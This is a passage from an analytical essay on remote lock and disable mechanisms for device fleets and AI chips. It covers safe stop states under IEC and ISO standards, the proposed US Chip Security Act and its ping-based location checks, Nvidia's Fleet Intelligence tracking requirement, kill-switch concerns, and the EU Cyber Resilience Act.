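| Failed quote | An update the verifier doesn't know about | Withhold new keys and read the event log | A hash that matches no approved release |
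| Silence | A power cut or broken mast | Compare with neighbouring cameras | Only this camera is silent |
| Tamper alarm | Heat, vibration or a worn sensor | Withhold new keys and send a technician | A second, independent signal |
| Confirmed theft | A wrong serial number in the report | Revoke credentials, then lock and erase | Nothing further, once someone has checked the number |
| Revoked root key | None needed: the key is unsafe, whatever the state of the cameras | Move the cameras to a new key | A camera that cannot move to the new key |

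If a quote fails because its signature is wrong, the verifier can't trust anything in the report. If the signature is right but one hash is unfamiliar, the authority can ask the supplier whether it has released a new version of that software. In that case, reloading approved software is often better than locking the camera, because it repairs the fault whether an attacker or a failed update caused it.

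Operators should wait longest before disabling a device that has stopped reporting, because theft and a storm outage look the same from the server. A lease, which lets a device run only for a set period unless the server renews it, stops a silent device without anyone having to decide, but it also stops cameras that are working properly during a long outage.

Disabling a camera after a confirmed theft does almost no harm, because it is no longer monitoring the road. Under the rule, it should then be disabled even if the chance of saving anything is small. The main risk is a clerical error that disables the wrong camera, such as 4,271 instead of 4,217.

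Revoking a root key affects all 10,000 cameras at once. A copy of the key that signs endorsement certificates is almost no evidence that anyone has tampered with a particular camera, and disabling every camera would do more damage than most thieves could. The authority should keep the cameras working while it relies on its own list of genuine endorsement keys and issues new certificates in batches. This changeover is more urgent if the stolen key signs firmware.

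How quickly a device must respond determines whether a person can be involved. A drill may reach a chip within seconds of triggering a sensor, so the camera has to erase its keys without waiting for approval. A remote lock can usually wait a few minutes for two people to approve it. It therefore makes sense to limit the automatic response to actions the authority can undo by loading new keys, and to require human approval for anything that affects many cameras or ruins hardware.

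### Where stopping is itself dangerous

A stopped camera hurts nobody directly, but other machines may drop what they are carrying, fall out of the sky or leave a patient without treatment if they stop. Powering off is only sometimes safe, so engineers define a "safe state" for each machine, in which it can remain without harming anyone.

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power and then cuts power to the motors. In a category 2 stop, the machine halts but keeps its motors powered. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment.

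A warehouse robot shows why the choice matters. Cutting power could make a suction gripper drop its box, while braking too hard could tip a tall load. If the robot travels at 2 metres a second and can safely slow by 1 metre per second every second, it needs:

2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop

A category 1 stop gives the robot the distance it needs to stop. Afterwards, the robot should hold its load, keep its brakes on and not block fire exits. A remote lock should therefore request this sequence from the robot's safety controller rather than simply shut down the computer that runs the AI model.

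Another standard, ISO 13850, requires a person to reset an emergency stop by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Similarly, a remote unlock command should make the robot available again, but somebody who can see the area around the robot should start it. A remote lock can't replace the emergency stop button, because the lock command may arrive late or not at all. The lock must also never disable that button or the sensors that detect people.

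According to Feng and colleagues, IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, the older basic standards for safety electronics and industrial robots, concentrate on random hardware failures and software mistakes. This leaves a gap when an intruder sends a valid stop command, which involves neither. A safety rating under IEC 61508 measures how rarely a protective function fails when someone needs it, so a robot that often stops for no reason could still have a high rating. Feng and colleagues suggest testing recovery by deliberately introducing faults and recording how often the machine's fallback routine works and how long it takes.

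A drone in flight cannot safely stay where it is for long. If its motors cut out at 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, hits the ground at around 160 km/h. The EU's 2019 product rules for drones require several classes to have a predictable way to regain a lost data link or to end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. A remote disable should also limit that risk, by blocking the next take-off or ordering the drone to land at a site chosen in advance. An attacker who controls the flight software may be able to block the landing order, so a separate controller must be able to land the drone. Cutting the motors makes sense only if the drone is about to cause worse harm than its fall would.

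Disabling a medical device may itself endanger the patient. A ventilator that fails attestation may be running malicious software, but switching it off stops the patient's breathing support. The safety standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, uses the term "essential performance" for functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. A remote disable should leave those functions running. On a ventilator, it could switch off the AI model that adjusts the settings, sound an alarm, and hold the last settings a clinician approved until staff bring a replacement.

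| Device | What a sudden stop can do | Suitable safe state | When to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside camera | Leave a stopped lorry unnoticed | Off, with the gap visible to the control room | After checking whether neighbours cover the road |
| Warehouse robot | Drop or tip its load, or block an exit | Halted, load held, brakes on | After a controlled stop |
| Drone in flight | Fall on someone | On the ground at a chosen site | Before take-off or after landing |
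| Ventilator with an AI controller | Stop the patient's breathing support | Basic ventilation under clinicians' control, AI off | After staff have connected a replacement |

The disabling rule represents these differences as the harm caused by stopping a sound device. Cutting the drone's motors in flight could kill someone, while cancelling its next take-off could make a parcel late. Even strong evidence of tampering may justify only cancelling the take-off.

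### Who knows enough to decide

Applying the rule takes three estimates, and a different party is best placed to make each one. The maker may be best able to judge whether an alarm is real, because it sees the same fault or attack across many customers. The owner knows what would be lost by stopping a device on a given day. A government may be the only party that gives full weight to harm to outsiders, such as the victims of an attack launched from hijacked cameras.

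| Who holds the power | Best argument for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bears the cost of a wrong shutdown and knows what the device is doing | May ignore harm to others or lack security staff |
| Maker | Sees attacks across many customers and can repair the software | Can use the power in a commercial dispute, lose it to intruders or go bankrupt |
| State | Can act for people outside the contract | Can use the power for political ends, and other states may demand the same |

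The owners of the disabled solar inverters have already experienced the risk of maker control shown in this table. Owner control isn't safe by itself either, since the intruders at Stryker used the company's own authority over its devices.

The debate over whether a government should be able to check or stop hardware after its sale is most developed for the data-centre chips that train and run large AI models. Few of the proposals would apply to a roadside camera, but they raise the same question.

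### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way of checking that the chips have not been diverted. Bill Huizenga, the Republican congressman who leads the Act in the House of Representatives, proposed a detailed version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

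Under this version, the Commerce Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days on which checks are feasible, and issue final rules within a year. The permitted checks include:

- inspections or stock counts where the customer keeps the chips
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for every chip
- "ping" checks, in which a trusted server estimates the chip's location from its replies
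- other methods that give significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they are legal declarations and need no TPM or signed quote.

If a check can't confirm where a chip is, the rules may require the company to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Under the text, an investigation may follow, but the chip keeps working.

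The amendment also states that it does not instruct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or any feature that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the Act by an AI safety advocacy group, describes the Act as explicitly forbidding kill switches. That overstates the text, which does not ban them.

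Most edge devices fall outside the Act. The June text covers certain export-controlled chips and computers and excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres. That would exclude the Jetson in a roadside camera and nearly all robots, drones and medical devices. The Act might cover an exported server with data-centre processors, even in a roadside cabinet. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States.

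The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By July, senators planned to put it into their version of the defence bill, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but not endorsed them, The Korea Times reported in November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval the Act needed gave it on 3 December. People familiar with the negotiations told her that the chip bills had changed little. The final text was still unpublished, and Congress had yet to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.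 The June wording may therefore differ from the law in important details, including the disclaimers.

### Whether location checks would work

Supporters of the Act point to the scale of smuggling. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. FDD Action, which lobbies for tougher policy on China, cites in its *Action Alert* (2026) a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025. FDD Action argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security can't keep up without technical help, and CAIS Action Fund argues that further delay would be dangerous. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Act would add work for only ten full-time government employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026 to 2031, so companies would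 do most of the checking.

The ping check that supporters favour uses a simple physical limit. A server sends a random number, the chip signs it and replies, and the server times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond:

greatest possible distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds would show that the chip is not in mainland China. CAIS Action Fund claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). Proving that a chip is that close using the speed-of-light limit alone would require a reply within about half a millisecond, and therefore a nearby server and a fast, direct connection.

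The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group that opposes the Act, calls such timing methods complex and often unreliable for finding an exact location. That objection is stronger for chips near a border than for chips in Singapore. The check also depends on the signing key staying in the chip. If someone extracted the key, as researchers did with an Intel server's key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in China.

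Location is also only part of what the government wants to know. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to an ordinary cloud service or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. Senator Tom Cotton's office, which leads the Act in the Senate, concedes in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". A check that catches some smuggling may still be worth having, provided a missing or late reply leads to an inquiry rather than an automatic penalty, because any large fleet will produce many innocent failures, as the alarm calculation for the cameras showed.

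Industry groups object to making the checks compulsory before anyone has tested them properly. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade bodies asked lawmakers to evaluate the technology with NIST and chip engineers first. Their best argument is that a mistake in a mandated mechanism would affect every exported chip at once.

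Their claim that chip tracking is infeasible has weakened. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But the company has since begun requiring something similar of its customers.

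### Nvidia's tracking rule

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. For Commerce Department audits, the software can verify which chips a customer has and where they are, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Customers get it free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

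EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking software estimates location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what will happen to customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The announcement does not give Nvidia any new power to switch processors off.

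The rule shows that a maker can impose tracking through its contracts without waiting for a law, but not yet that tracking stops smuggling. The 100,000 processors are fewer than the chips that CAIS Action Fund estimates smugglers took to China in 2024. A smuggler is also unlikely to leave the software running, so Nvidia would have to notice which processors had stopped reporting and find out why.

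### From checking a chip to stopping it

Nvidia opposes kill switches partly because of where its chips are used. Its August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars among the machines that use its chips. A switch inside a chip has no information about which machine it would stop. A drone, a robot and a ventilator each need a different safe state, and only the machine's designer can provide it. This is a strong argument against chip-level switches in edge devices, but a weaker one against switches in data-centre processors, where a sudden stop usually means losing money and work.

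The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger lives if the surrounding system has no proper fallback. It is also concerned that a location mechanism would give attackers a new way into chips that American and allied governments use themselves. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. The following year a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access feature, and the plan collapsed.

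CAIS Action Fund replies that the comparison fails, because a ping check reads no messages, needs no new hardware and can't slow or stop a chip. The check would use the remote attestation that Nvidia's processors already offer. This answers most of the worry about the ping check itself, though any added software can have bugs, but it doesn't settle what might come later. The Senate bill that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticised directed officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. Huizenga's June text drops that instruction but still requires the Secretary to examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, and allows stricter requirements to follow.

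According to Newsroom America, Foster already plans to follow the current Act with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. That would be much closer to a lease than to a location check, and someone could refuse to renew the licence. Supporters of the Act can reasonably say that it contains no kill switch, but opponents can reasonably ask whether a system of regular checks makes one easier to add.

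Foreign buyers have the most to lose if a kill switch is added to a chip. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, gives the example of a country whose defence system depends on chips that their maker could switch off under export rules. He also notes that there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it remotely disabled chips over an export violation. The fear is therefore about what a supplier could do, as with the Yutong buses in Oslo. A promise not to build a kill switch gives a buyer only limited protection if the maker can still update the chip's firmware remotely.

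Unproven suspicions can affect trade. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in its H20 chip, and that Nvidia denied there was one. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled.

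In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The example shows that buyers can avoid a supplier whose government imposes heavy conditions. But those rules restricted the sale itself, whereas CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks could allow more sales, because the alternative is to block exports to whole regions where smuggling is common. Whether location checks would reduce or increase sales overall depends on how much buyers trust them and whether Washington relaxes other restrictions in return. The June text only asks the Secretary to recommend ways to relax them.

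### What the EU asks of edge products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to the road authority because it covers most connected products sold in the EU, including cameras and many robots. It excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. As adopted in 2024, the regulation required makers to report attacks on their products from 11 September 2026, with most other duties applying from 11 December 2027.

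Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and protect programs, settings and commands from unauthorised changes. They must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These rules would be a large improvement on the private notices that left some Jetson owners waiting during 2026.

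The regulation does not require a TPM, remote attestation or a remote off-switch, but some of its requirements affect how a maker could design an off-switch. The product has to protect its essential functions even after an incident, which is a reason not to design a camera that shuts down at the first failed check. Users must also be able to delete their data and settings permanently, so an erase function has to be available to the owner as well as the maker. Where automatic updates apply, users must be able to opt out or postpone them. National authorities can order a dangerous product off the market or have it recalled, but the regulation gives them no way to send commands to devices already in use.

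### Dividing the power over a camera fleet

The road authority that owns the 10,000 cameras has the best claim to control their lock and erase commands. It answers for road safety, knows which tunnels have only one camera, and can send someone to look. It should hold the command keys itself and require two people to approve any command that affects more than one camera. The maker should be able to supply signed updates and warn of attacks, but the authority should decide when to install the updates.

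An owner may do nothing while hijacked cameras attack others. The mobile operator can block the harmful traffic, which protects the victims without giving an outsider control of the cameras. If a government needs to go further, it can order the owner to act, preferably under a law that allows an appeal and specifies who pays for a mistaken shutdown. Letting a ministry hold a permanent command key would be faster, but an intruder who stole the key could shut down every fleet it covered.

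Smaller owners may have no one who can manage keys or assess an alarm at night. A shop with three cameras may reasonably let the maker lock a stolen one, provided that the contract allows locking only after the shop reports a theft, and never over unpaid bills. The contract should also specify who can unlock the cameras if the maker goes out of business.
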